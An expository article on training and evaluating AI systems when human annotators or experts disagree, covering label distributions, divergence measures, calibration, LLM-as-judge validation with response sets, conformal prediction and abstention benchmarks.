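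*Label Distribution Learning* (Geng, 2014) sets out a general method for training on such data. The input is a list of numbers describing an item, such as the measured features of a photograph. The target is another list, with one number for each possible label. These numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In one of Geng's datasets, 60 people scored photographs of faces for six emotions. An ordinary training set would record only the strongest emotion, while the target here might be 70% happiness, 20% surprise and 10% fear.

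The model gives each label *i* a probability p_i, and training adjusts the model to bring these probabilities closer to the target shares d_i. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(d, p) = Σ d_i ln(d_i / p_i)

The target shares d_i are fixed, so minimising this gap is the same as minimising the cross-entropy, −Σ d_i ln p_i. If the recorded label has a share of 1 and the others 0, the cross-entropy reduces to −ln p for that label, the usual loss for learning a single label. Ordinary training is therefore a special case of Geng's method.

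The two losses lead to different predictions on a file on which ten experts split six to four. If the makers record only the majority answer, the loss keeps falling as p, the model's probability for that answer, approaches 100%. If they record the distribution, the loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 60%. The loss is also lowest at 60% if the model trains on ten copies of the file, each labeled with one expert's vote, so the makers can use ordinary training software if they have kept the individual votes.

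For Geng, a label's share is its part in a full description of the item, so every label with a share above zero is correct to some degree. He warned against reading the share as the probability that the label is correct. His definition makes sense for a face that looks both happy and surprised, or a landscape with sky and water. It doesn't fit a yes-or-no question, such as whether an infection killed a patient, even though the same formulas can be applied to experts' votes on it.

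### Scoring against a distribution

Researchers can also use cross-entropy to test a finished system. It equals the system's expected log loss if they draw one of the ten votes at random and score the system as −ln of the probability it gave to that answer. On a file split six to four, a system that gives the majority answer 60% has an expected loss of 0.67. One that gives it 95% has 1.23, because it takes a large loss on the four votes that go the other way.

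The Jensen–Shannon distance compares both distributions with their average, m = (d + p) / 2:

JS(d, p) = √[½ KL(d, m) + ½ KL(p, m)]

With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1, as *SHALA-LLM* (2026) explains. Some papers report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which omits the square root, so readers need to check which one a figure refers to. Total variation is simpler:

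TV(d, p) = ½ Σ |d_i − p_i|

On a yes-or-no question, this is the difference between the predicted and actual share of yes votes. The Manhattan distance is the same sum without the ½.

| Probability given to the majority answer | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 1.23 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.49 | 0.40 |
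| 5% | 1.82 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Cross-entropy is almost the same for predictions of 60% and 50%, but it has no upper limit when a system rules out an answer some experts gave. Its lowest possible value is 0.67 for a six-to-four split and 0 for a unanimous vote, so an average over many files partly measures how divided the experts were. The two distances are always 0 for a perfect match, and their upper limit keeps one very bad prediction from dominating the average.

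None of these measures accounts for any order among the answers. If every expert rates a risk as 5 on a five-point scale, total variation is the same for a system that predicts 4 as for one that predicts 1. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the amount of probability that has to move to match the experts' ratings by how far it has to move, so it is 1 for the first system and 4 for the second.

Ten votes give only a rough estimate of what the profession thinks. The standard error of a 60% share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 31% to 83%. Suppose 60% of the profession would say yes on each of many files, and a different panel of ten judges each file. A system that always says 60% will differ from the panel's share by 12 points on average, and one that always says 50% will differ by 15. The makers could easily conclude that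 the two systems are equally good.

Few votes also distort the distances. If the true share is 75%, total variation is lowest on average for a system that predicts 80%, because the median result for a panel of ten is eight votes. With one expert per file, the best prediction is 100%. Under cross-entropy or the soft Brier score, a system gets its best expected score by predicting the true share, however few experts voted. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) defines the soft Brier score as the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual shares.

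### From tiny photographs to the Learning With Disagreements tasks

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 human judgments of 10,000 photographs. About 51 people sorted each photograph into one of ten categories, such as cat, deer or truck. The photographs were only 32 pixels square, so some were hard to make out. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, keeps all their answers.

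The researchers trained eight kinds of image-recognition network on these vote shares, and trained the same networks on single labels for comparison. Average accuracy on a standard set of other photographs was 84.5% with vote shares and 83.5% with single labels. On photographs less like the training images, such as a zebra in place of a horse, it was 51.4% with vote shares and 49.4% with single labels. The networks trained on vote shares were also much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

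The votes helped because they showed which things look alike. If some people mistake a blurry cat for a dog, the picture probably resembles a dog. Peterson and colleagues could confirm the benefit because each photograph already had a category recorded independently of the new votes. Their result is good evidence that disagreement can help a system learn to answer questions with known answers, but it doesn't show what to do when nobody knows the answer.

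Accuracy does not always improve either. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) reports that training on an expert's graded judgments of old handwriting brought models significantly closer to the expert's distribution but did not significantly change their accuracy. The paper also notes that comparing models on their distance from the expert favours those trained on the graded judgments, because their training minimised much the same quantity.

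Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, studied questions without such a reference. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new answers for each of 4,645 items. About two-thirds of the items are sentence pairs to be judged true, false or open, as in VariErr NLI. The researchers chose these pairs because only three of five earlier annotators had agreed on an answer.

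One item describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on. Three of the five earlier annotators thought this established that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones thought it left the question open. Another item, on whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety", split the new annotators 50 to 50. The majority answer changed for 25% of the items from one source and 32% of those from another, so a narrow vote by a small panel is a poor guide to how a larger panel would vote.

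Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they could not treat it as a sign of careless work. Instead, they mixed in items on which more than 95% of earlier annotators had agreed, and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of those right. To see how well the distributions could be reproduced, they gave a sample of items to 100 new annotators. The two groups' answers were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart in Jensen–Shannon distance. The best language models of the time never came closer than 0.2 to the human distributions, and on one of the three collections none beat a baseline that gave every answer equal probability. The models that best predicted the majority answer were often not the closest to the distribution, so accuracy and closeness to the distribution need to be measured separately.

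The Learning With Disagreements competitions made this kind of test a regular event. Basile and colleagues cited the first, held in 2021, in their case against single gold labels. The second, in 2023, used only subjective tasks, such as detecting hate speech and misogyny, for which its organisers considered training on one merged label "obviously inappropriate" (*SemEval-2023 Task 11*, 2023).

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the Learning with Disagreements shared task. Teams could predict the distribution of answers to each item, each individual annotator's answer, or both. To score predicted distributions, the organisers replaced cross-entropy with the Manhattan distance, or with the Wasserstein distance for answers on a scale. The table shows the results for predicting distributions, where lower scores are better.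 The baseline gives every item the most frequent distribution in the training data.

| Judgment | Possible answers | Measure | Best entry | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply sarcastic? | 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 |
| Is the reply ironic? | Yes or no | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | One or more of three labels | Adapted Manhattan | 0.233 | 0.595 |

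On the irony task, the best entry's Manhattan distance of 0.422 means that it was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Much of an error this large is to be expected when each item has only about five votes. Even a system that correctly predicted a true 60:40 split would differ from the split among five votes by about 17 points on average.

The three highest-ranked teams overall predicted each annotator's answers first and then added them up. This worked much better on the two tasks where the same four people had judged everything. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the best entry was off by 8% of the scale per annotator, compared with 36% for a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer. On the irony task, which had 506 annotators, the best entry got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues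 acknowledge that every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. A system built this way for the invented test might therefore learn to predict how its ten experts vote but not how an eleventh would.

### Do language models reproduce the spread of human answers?

If language models could predict how experts' opinions split, the people building an evaluation set would need fewer experts. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly discouraging, particularly for models trained to reason.

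*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan et al., 2025) compared two kinds of model built on the same base models. One kind was trained mainly on human feedback, and the other was trained to reason at length about problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Both kinds estimated what share of annotators would call a post hateful, detect a particular emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot response to another. On the most contested items, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons.

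The models trained on feedback improved in 70% of comparisons when Ni and colleagues asked them to think step by step, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The researchers suspect that training on problems with a single answer makes it harder for a model to represent several defensible ones. They read 40 cases where the two kinds of model differed, and in 85% of them the reasoning model had assumed that every annotator would apply the guidelines the same way.

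The contested items also give a simple standard for judging both kinds. Between a third and a half of the annotators dissented on each one, so a system that always answered 50% would have been at most 17 points off. The language models were 19 to 29 points off on average, depending on the dataset and how they reasoned. The comparison is a little unfair because the models were not told that every item was contested. Still, a much smaller model trained on thousands of human answers came closer than the best language model on four of the five datasets.

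Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, tested eight newer reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked people and models how likely one event was given another, for example that crops perished after a drought. Between 25 and 30 people answered each of 210 questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model answered every question 30 times. The models matched people fairly well on very likely and very unlikely events but poorly on those in between, where people differed most. A new group of people, however, matched the original group about equally well across the whole scale. Gemini 3's answers also varied less than the human answers on every question.

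Asking one model the same question 30 times shows how consistent the model is, not how much 30 people would disagree. A model that always answers 70 might still be able to predict that people would disagree. Ni and colleagues found that, on contested items, asking a model what share of annotators would give each answer worked better than counting its repeated answers in 98% of comparisons. Kamath and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against substituting one model's repeated answers for a panel, but weaker evidence about what a model could predict if asked directly.

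Combining several different models may bring their answers closer to the distribution of human opinion. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), the total variation distance between two groups of human annotators was 0.45. The distance from the human annotators was 0.57 for GPT-5, 0.49 for a combination of models, and 0.75 for a randomised baseline. Models' answers can also indicate that a question is contested without showing how people divide on it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often on questions where three human annotators disagreed. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how people appraise emotional situations, models did little better than chance at reproducing the pattern of human disagreement.

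Newer models have replaced most of the models in these studies, and the judges were rarely specialists. Anyone who wants to use a current model to predict how pathologists or lawyers would divide should first test it against a panel of those specialists.

### A vote share is not a probability of truth

Suppose a system predicts experts' votes perfectly. When six of ten experts judge that an infection killed a patient, the system outputs 60%. That agreement does not by itself show that there was a 60% chance the infection caused the death.

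The share of experts who vote "yes" estimates the probability that "yes" is true if all ten have the same evidence, that evidence makes "yes" 60% likely, and each expert independently votes yes with 60% probability. The estimate would then get closer to the true probability with more experts. But experts don't usually vote that way. If all ten thought "yes" was 60% likely and each gave the likelier answer, all ten would vote yes.

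If the experts instead reach their conclusions independently and each is right with probability *r*, the votes have to be combined differently. Suppose yes and no were equally likely before anyone voted. Four of the six majority votes cancel against the four minority votes, which leaves two votes in the majority's favour:

P(majority right) = r² / (r² + (1 − r)²)

If each expert is right 70% of the time (*r* = 70%), the majority has an 84% chance of being right. That chance would equal the 60% vote share only if each expert were right about 55% of the time. The vote share and the probability of truth therefore usually differ, even when experts are independent and equally able, and the difference grows with the size of the panel. If 100 such experts split 60 to 40, the majority is almost certainly right under the formula, though its vote share is still 60%.

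A lasting 60:40 split among 100 judges would also be a reason to doubt the formula's assumptions, since judges who were each right 70% of the time should usually produce about 70 correct votes. The file may be harder than most, giving each judge a 60% chance of being right, or it may be misleading, giving each a 40% chance and making the majority wrong. Both would produce the same split, so we could not determine which is true by collecting any number of extra votes from the same kind of judge.

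The table shows how much the chance that the majority is right can vary for one six-to-four vote, again starting from even odds.

| What produced the six-to-four vote | Chance that the six are right |
|---|---|
| Each expert votes at random according to the same well-founded 60% belief | 60% |
| All ten are independent and right 60% of the time | 69% |
| All ten are independent and right 70% of the time | 84% |
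| The six all rely on one textbook and the four are independent, with each source right 70% of the time | 7% |
| One of the four has evidence that makes that expert right 99% of the time, and the other nine are right 60% of the time | 3% |
| The six and the four apply different standards | No single figure |

In the textbook case, six votes provide no more evidence than one, because experts with the same training can make the same mistake. The invented panel has a similar problem even if its members trained separately, because they discussed the files before their final vote. Their private votes from before the discussion are closer to independent.

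One of ten experts might disagree with the rest after recognising a rare drug reaction that the other nine have never seen. Counting votes gives this expert's opinion a tenth of the weight. Written reasons would be more useful, because the evaluation set's makers could ask the other nine whether the reaction changes their minds.

The last row applies to the file about the nurse's delay if all ten experts agree on the facts, but six apply the 15-minute standard and four the more lenient one. The vote then measures how many experts hold each standard, not the probability that some hidden fact is true. Once somebody chooses a standard, the answer is certain.

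A split does not show that the individual judges were in doubt. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which the same five people judged 225 statements twice, once against a written description and once against the photograph it described, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. For the written descriptions, average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed and 4.7 when they split three to two, so many of them had apparently reached different conclusions with some confidence. Seeing the photograph reduced disagreement on 63 items and increased it on 85, so the extra information did not reliably lead to agreement.

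Scoring systems against expert votes can favor the one that is further from the truth. Suppose a panel splits 60:40 on a cause of death, with the minority choosing a rare drug reaction. One system predicts that split exactly, while another gives the drug reaction 95%. Scored against the votes, the first system's loss is 0.67 and the second's is 1.82. If a later test confirms the reaction, the first system's loss against the truth is 0.92 and the second's is 0.05.

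### Measuring calibration when people disagree

A similar confusion affects tests of confidence. A system is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 90% of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence. Researchers usually measure this by sorting a system's *N* answers into groups with similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

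Here n_k is the number of answers in group *k*, and the other two terms are that group's accuracy and average confidence.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration against majority answers penalizes a system for reporting human disagreement accurately. They imagined an "oracle" that knows the exact share of people who chose each answer and gives those shares as its probabilities. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree. On part of ChaosNLI, the oracle had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. In the invented test, a system that gave the majority answer 60% on all 30 split files would have an error of 0.40, and could eliminate it only by giving that answer 100%.

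A common correction, which rescales all of a model's confidence figures by one factor, reduced the ordinary model's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the model's average total variation from the human answers fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction made both very bad and nearly perfect predictions rarer. Baan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a system's probabilities with the human distribution item by item. They also checked whether the system's uncertainty matches that of the human answers and whether it ranks the answers in the same order.

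Their argument shows that researchers should not judge predicted vote shares against majority labels, but calibration can still be meaningful when people disagree. When cases have hidden answers that later come to light, researchers can check whether the system's 90% judgments were right 90% of the time. Measuring how closely the system matches the human distribution cannot replace that check, because a system can reproduce a profession's mistakes exactly.

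The remedy is to ask the system for two numbers. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that some papers treat a model's probabilities as its confidence in being right, while others treat them as a forecast of how people will answer. One set of probabilities can't represent both, since an even split might mean that people are divided or that the model is uncertain. The makers could ask the system what share of qualified experts would blame the infection, and separately how likely it is that the infection was the cause. They can score the first answer against the votes now and the second if new evidence settles the case.

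Distinguishing expert disagreement from uncertainty in the evidence also matters in training. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) describes a method for training a model to express more uncertainty where annotators disagree more. That may suit judgments about whether a text is subjective. But a model trained this way on medical files could learn to express uncertainty whenever doctors disagree, even when the evidence in the file is conclusive.

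### When opinion is the target

Some questions may have no correct answer. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve human disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), not just because it improves performance. They focus mainly on preference data, in which people choose the better of two AI responses and developers train models on the choices. People may reasonably differ over how much they value brevity, warmth or detail. The paper cites a study of two such datasets that found disagreement in more than 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of these disagreements to pure error.

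The objection about truth doesn't apply if the makers want to know how a profession or the public divides over a question of taste or policy, because a 60:40 split is then the fact the system should report. But the makers must decide whose opinions to sample. Ten senior doctors can represent medical opinion only roughly, and they can't represent patients. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They recommend defining the population first, recruiting people from its different groups, and releasing each person's answers instead of an average.

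Knowing the distribution of opinion doesn't settle how a system should use it. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring "pluralism fidelity", or how closely the distribution of a model's outputs matches that of human responses. If 60% of people would remove a disputed joke, a moderation system could score perfectly by removing it 60% of the time, but each user's treatment would then be a matter of luck. For cases that need a single decision, Xu and colleagues offer a better model, the court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting opinions with it. A system could likewise apply one policy consistently while reporting how many people reject it and why.

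## Can an item have several right answers, or none that can be determined?

A label distribution shows how many experts chose each answer, but not whether they would have accepted another one. In the file about the nurse's delay, several experts might consider both verdicts defensible and pick one only because the form allows only one. The makers of the invented test set could instead collect response sets, where each expert marks every answer they consider defensible. The makers could also make "undetermined" the expected answer for files that the evidence cannot settle.

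### What a forced choice hides

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in AI judges, language models that grade other AI systems' outputs for qualities such as helpfulness or toxicity. Developers usually validate a judge by asking several people to rate the same outputs, taking the majority rating as the reference label, and counting how often the judge matches it. Each person makes a forced choice, picking one option even if they find several reasonable.

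Suppose ten people rate two online comments, and anyone who finds both ratings reasonable picks "not toxic".

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Forced votes for "toxic" | Would accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Second comment | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The forced votes are identical, although four times as many people would accept "toxic" for the first comment. If *t* is the share who accept only "toxic", *b* the share who accept both, and *f* the chance that someone who accepts both picks "toxic", the share of forced votes for "toxic" is

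v = t + f × b

Here *f* is 0, so *v* is 0.2 for both comments. An evaluator who knows only *v* cannot work out both *t* and *b*, however many people vote. Guerdan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their model starts with the response sets that people would give after careful thought, allows for slips of attention, and then has each person pick one option from their set. Even without slips, the forced choices reveal the response sets only if the form has an option for every combination that people might accept.

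Suppose a company wants to hide any comment that at least half of raters would accept as "toxic". It should hide the first comment and keep the second. One AI judge rates both "not toxic", which matches the majority label both times but wrongly keeps the first comment. Another judge accepts both ratings for the first comment and only "not toxic" for the second, and these response sets lead to the right decision both times. However, if it has to choose one rating for the first comment, it picks "toxic", so it matches the majority label only once.

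Evaluators can collect response sets by asking people to select every reasonable option, or by adding a "maybe" option for anyone who accepts both answers. Coverage then measures how often the AI judge's answer is one that a chosen share of people accept. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between the share of people who accept each option and the AI judge's probability of accepting it. For the first comment, the human shares are 0.8 for "toxic" and 0.8 for "not toxic", which total more than 1 because people can accept both. An AI judge with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would have an error of (0.1² + 0.2²) / 2, or 0.025.

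### Which AI judge wins?

Guerdan and colleagues first compared these measures in simulations. They generated human ratings and a range of AI judges, used each measure to select a judge, and checked how often that judge's decisions to allow or hide an item matched those that the human response sets would produce. Agreement with the majority label was unreliable when people and AI judges leaned in opposite directions on items where they accepted both options. Slips of attention mattered less, even when 30% of the human response sets contained one, because they affected the scores of all the AI judges in similar ways. When the rating form had an option for every combination, one rating per item was enough to select judges about as well as three ratings per item on a form without those options.

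They then tested five language models on comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset of toxicity ratings. Nobody had collected response sets for these comments, and the data merged "not toxic" with "hard to say". The researchers therefore had to assume what share of that group would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often the selected judge's decisions matched people's under each assumption.

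| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge selected by majority agreement | Judge selected by mean squared error on response sets | Best of the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% | 61% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% | 66% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% | 68% |
| 30% | 55% | 79% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 96% | 100% |

When the assumed share was 30%, the standard method selected Claude Sonnet 3.5, which matched people's decisions 55% of the time, while Mistral Small matched them 84% of the time. The paper's finding that standard validation can select a judge that performs 34% worse comes from this comparison (55% is 34% lower than 84%). When the assumed share was 20% or below, the standard method selected the best judge, and the response-set measure selected a much worse one.

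The researchers supported the 30% assumption by noting that the two models closest to the human ratings had shares of 32% and 44% in their own answers. This is only indirect evidence about people, and the other three models had shares between 4% and 11%. The assumed share also affects what evaluators conclude about the system that produced the text. Raising it from 0% to 5% doubled the estimated proportion of toxic comments.

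The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, with a largest shortfall of 31%. This is firmer evidence that the problem extends beyond one dataset, though 31% is the worst case rather than a typical one. The makers of the invented test could avoid guessing the share by asking their ten experts for response sets directly. They should also ask for a reason for each answer marked, since a hurried expert could mark both answers on every file.

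### When the system gives several answers

An AI system can also respond with a set of answers. If the makers score only coverage, a system can score perfectly by listing every option, so they also need to consider set size. Conformal prediction is one way to choose that size.

The user first chooses a target, such as including the right answer 95% of the time. Researchers then take calibration cases that already have labels and note what probability the system gave to the correct label in each one. They find a cut-off that 95% of those probabilities reach. For a new case, the system lists every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off. If the new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, the method guarantees that

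P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where *X* is the case, *C(X)* is the set of answers, *Y* is the label, and α is the permitted miss rate, here 5%. The guarantee applies to whatever kind of label the researchers used for calibration. As Stutz et al. explain, calibrating on majority votes guarantees only that the sets will usually include the majority's answer. This is why their sets for skin conditions fell short when measured against individual experts' answers.

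The shortfall would arise in the invented test if a system always gave the panel's majority answer the highest probability. A set containing only that answer would include the majority label on all 100 files, so calibration on majority labels would make single answers look sufficient for a 95% target. But if one expert were drawn at random for each file, the sets would include that expert's answer only 88% of the time, because they would match on all 70 settled files but on an average of only 18 of the 30 split ones.

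Stutz et al. correct this by drawing many labels for each calibration case, in proportion to expert opinion, and calibrating on all of them. For the split files, 40% of the labels drawn would be the minority's answer, so the cut-off would have to fall until the system listed both answers for at least 18 of those files, and coverage would reach 95.2%.

However, the guarantee holds only on average. In this example, coverage would still be 100% on the settled files and 84% on the split ones, so a hospital that handled mostly split files would get less than 95% coverage.

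### Three reasons for not answering

If a system lists both "yes" and "no", its user learns that it could not rule out either answer, but not why. There are at least three possible reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Reason | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not know" | The system never learned the year in which a bridge opened | Looking up the date |
| "Nobody can tell from this evidence" | The file lacks the blood test that would show an infection | Finding the test result |
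| "Informed people differ" | Experts agree on when the nurse called a doctor but not on how soon nurses must call | Agreeing on a standard |

Many systems decide whether to answer a question by estimating how uncertain they are about their own answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that this is not enough, because identifying unanswerable questions requires a different signal. The study sorted models' responses into correct answers, wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. The pattern held for five models, but all were small by current standards.

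AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions from Artificial Analysis, measures how well models recognise the limits of their knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it cannot answer a question correctly. In November, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

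A model with a higher guessing rate can still give fewer wrong answers. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong on 5.9% of all questions, while one that answers 40% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest is wrong on 6.6%. Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy.

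Scoring rules affect whether guessing helps. On a test that counts only correct answers, a guess cannot lower the score. The AA-Omniscience Index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for declined questions. If the reward and penalty are equal, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

These questions have known answers, so declining to answer indicates a gap in the model's own knowledge. How often a model guesses on them is poor evidence of whether it would detect that a medical file lacks a decisive test result, or that experts disagree about which standard to apply.

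### Tests in which declining is correct

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer definitively. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dose per kilogram, and the dog's owner asks how much medicine to give without stating the dog's weight. A model can decline by saying that it does not know, asking for the missing fact, or explaining why the question is unanswerable.

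The researchers sorted the questions into six overlapping types. The last column of the table relates these to the three reasons above.

| Type | Why a model should decline | Closest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | The model does not know |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a necessary detail | Nobody can tell |
| Underspecified intent | The question does not make clear what the user wants | Nobody can tell |
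| Answer unknown | No documented, commonly agreed answer exists | Nobody can tell, or people differ |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint | People differ |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | None: the question needs correcting |

Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the items by copying mathematics and science questions that began with background information and deleting everything before the final question from the copies. They measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined to answer, and precision, the share of its refusals that were justified.

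Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of famous unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical conversations. Larger versions of the same model did hardly any better than smaller ones. Training to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average in the two models tested, even in mathematics and science, where it improved accuracy. Those models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Instructions describing when to decline helped models both with and without this training.

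Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Later work suggests that training matters more than size or general ability. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but did not express it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with only 3 billion parameters to decline unanswerable questions and say what was missing. The model matched or outperformed much larger models without this training, and stronger reasoning models were not consistently better than weaker ones.

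AbstentionBench gives the same credit for declining whatever the reason. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench's two categories, answerable and unanswerable, leave no place for a question that has an answer but is too hard for the model. A model that honestly says "I don't know" to a very difficult mathematics problem is marked wrong for declining. The makers of the invented test would need separate responses for "I cannot work this out", "the file does not settle this" and "experts apply different standards".

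Grading adds further uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response declined to answer, and it agreed with human annotation on 88% of a sample. *TIAR* (2026) used the same model as a judge and reports its accuracy as 82.3%. Errors at that rate could hide a small difference between two good systems. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* avoided the problem for its own model by training it to decline with one fixed phrase, which a program can detect exactly.

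### Questions on which people disagree

Declining to take a side is a different skill from noticing that a fact is missing. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested the first skill with questions that have two defensible answers, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Their No-Consensus Benchmark draws on ten datasets about moral dilemmas, causes, ambiguous language, unsolved questions, tastes, controversies and social norms. Where they had records of how people answered, they generally kept questions on which no more than 70% chose the same answer.

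Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered the questions directly, graded short arguments for each side, and took part in debates. They were fairly neutral when answering but much more likely to favour one side when grading or debating. Even when answering, GPT-4o often picked one of the two answers in an early trial without an explicit neutral option, so the researchers offered a neutral answer or a tie in the main tests. Guerdan and colleagues' "maybe" option solves the same problem for human raters.

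The grading result does not prove that the models had taken a position on the questions themselves. Their instructions were to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and Radharapu and colleagues found that the quality of the reasoning and presentation strongly influenced their verdicts. A model could prefer the argument for live music because it was better written, without having a view on live music. When a bare "yes" or "no" replaced the arguments, GPT-4o gave both sides very low scores and so appeared neutral. The pattern would still matter to a developer who trained a new model on such grades, because a consistent preference for one side's arguments could teach the new model to favour that side.

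Neutrality is also the wrong response to some questions in the benchmark. One item asks whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. Public disagreement about this would not show that historians who have studied the evidence disagree. For six of the ten datasets, the researchers had no distribution of human answers, and none of the ten came from a panel of specialists who had discussed each item. Testing whether a system recognises expert disagreement requires evidence that experts disagree. The invented panel's 30 split files would provide that evidence.

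### Credit for declining without rewarding evasion

A test that rewards declining to answer may encourage developers to train evasive systems. Adding answerable questions makes constant refusal less rewarding, but some scoring rules still favour it.

When used on its own, AbstentionBench's combined measure, the F1 score, can rank a system that declines every question above a more careful one. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* used a sample of 8,220 of its questions, of which 3,678 (44.7%) were unanswerable. A system that declined all of them would have 100% recall and 44.7% precision, for an F1 score of 0.62. A careful system that declined 40% of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones would score only 0.57. Researchers need to report accuracy on the answerable questions alongside F1, as *TIAR* does, because the system that declined everything would have an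 accuracy of zero.

Pairing the items solves the problem more directly. *Dr. No* (2026) describes MM-UPD, a set of multiple-choice questions about images that pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, made, for example, by removing the correct option. Under its "dual accuracy" measure, a model earns credit only if it answers the solvable question correctly and declines the other. A model that always declines or always answers therefore scores zero. If a model declines at random with probability *q* and is always right when it answers, its expected score is *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%.

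The makers of the invented test could pair many of the 30 split files with a similar file that experts can decide. The file paired with the nurse's might state that the hospital required a call within 15 minutes and that the nurse waited 40. If all ten experts agree that this delay was unacceptable, a system would earn credit for calling the original file unresolved only if it also judged the delay in the second file unacceptable.

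The answerable and unanswerable versions of an item have to be hard to tell apart by appearance. Kirichenko and colleagues made questions unanswerable by deleting information, which also made them shorter, so a model could learn to decline short questions without understanding what was missing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) used answerable and unanswerable questions of closely matched difficulty, along with human judgments of which were answerable. Such judgments can reveal items that are not clearly one or the other. The makers of an evaluation set could replace a decisive laboratory report with an irrelevant one of the same length, then check whether a simple program given only length and topic can tell the two versions apart.

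Artificial gaps can be unrealistic even when closely matched. *EARS* (2026) cautions that altered questions may not reflect what people actually ask or the practical limits that make their questions unanswerable. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* partly addressed this by also testing real users' questions that contained false assumptions against other real questions from the same source and period. The invented test would likewise need both its original split files and the planted gaps.

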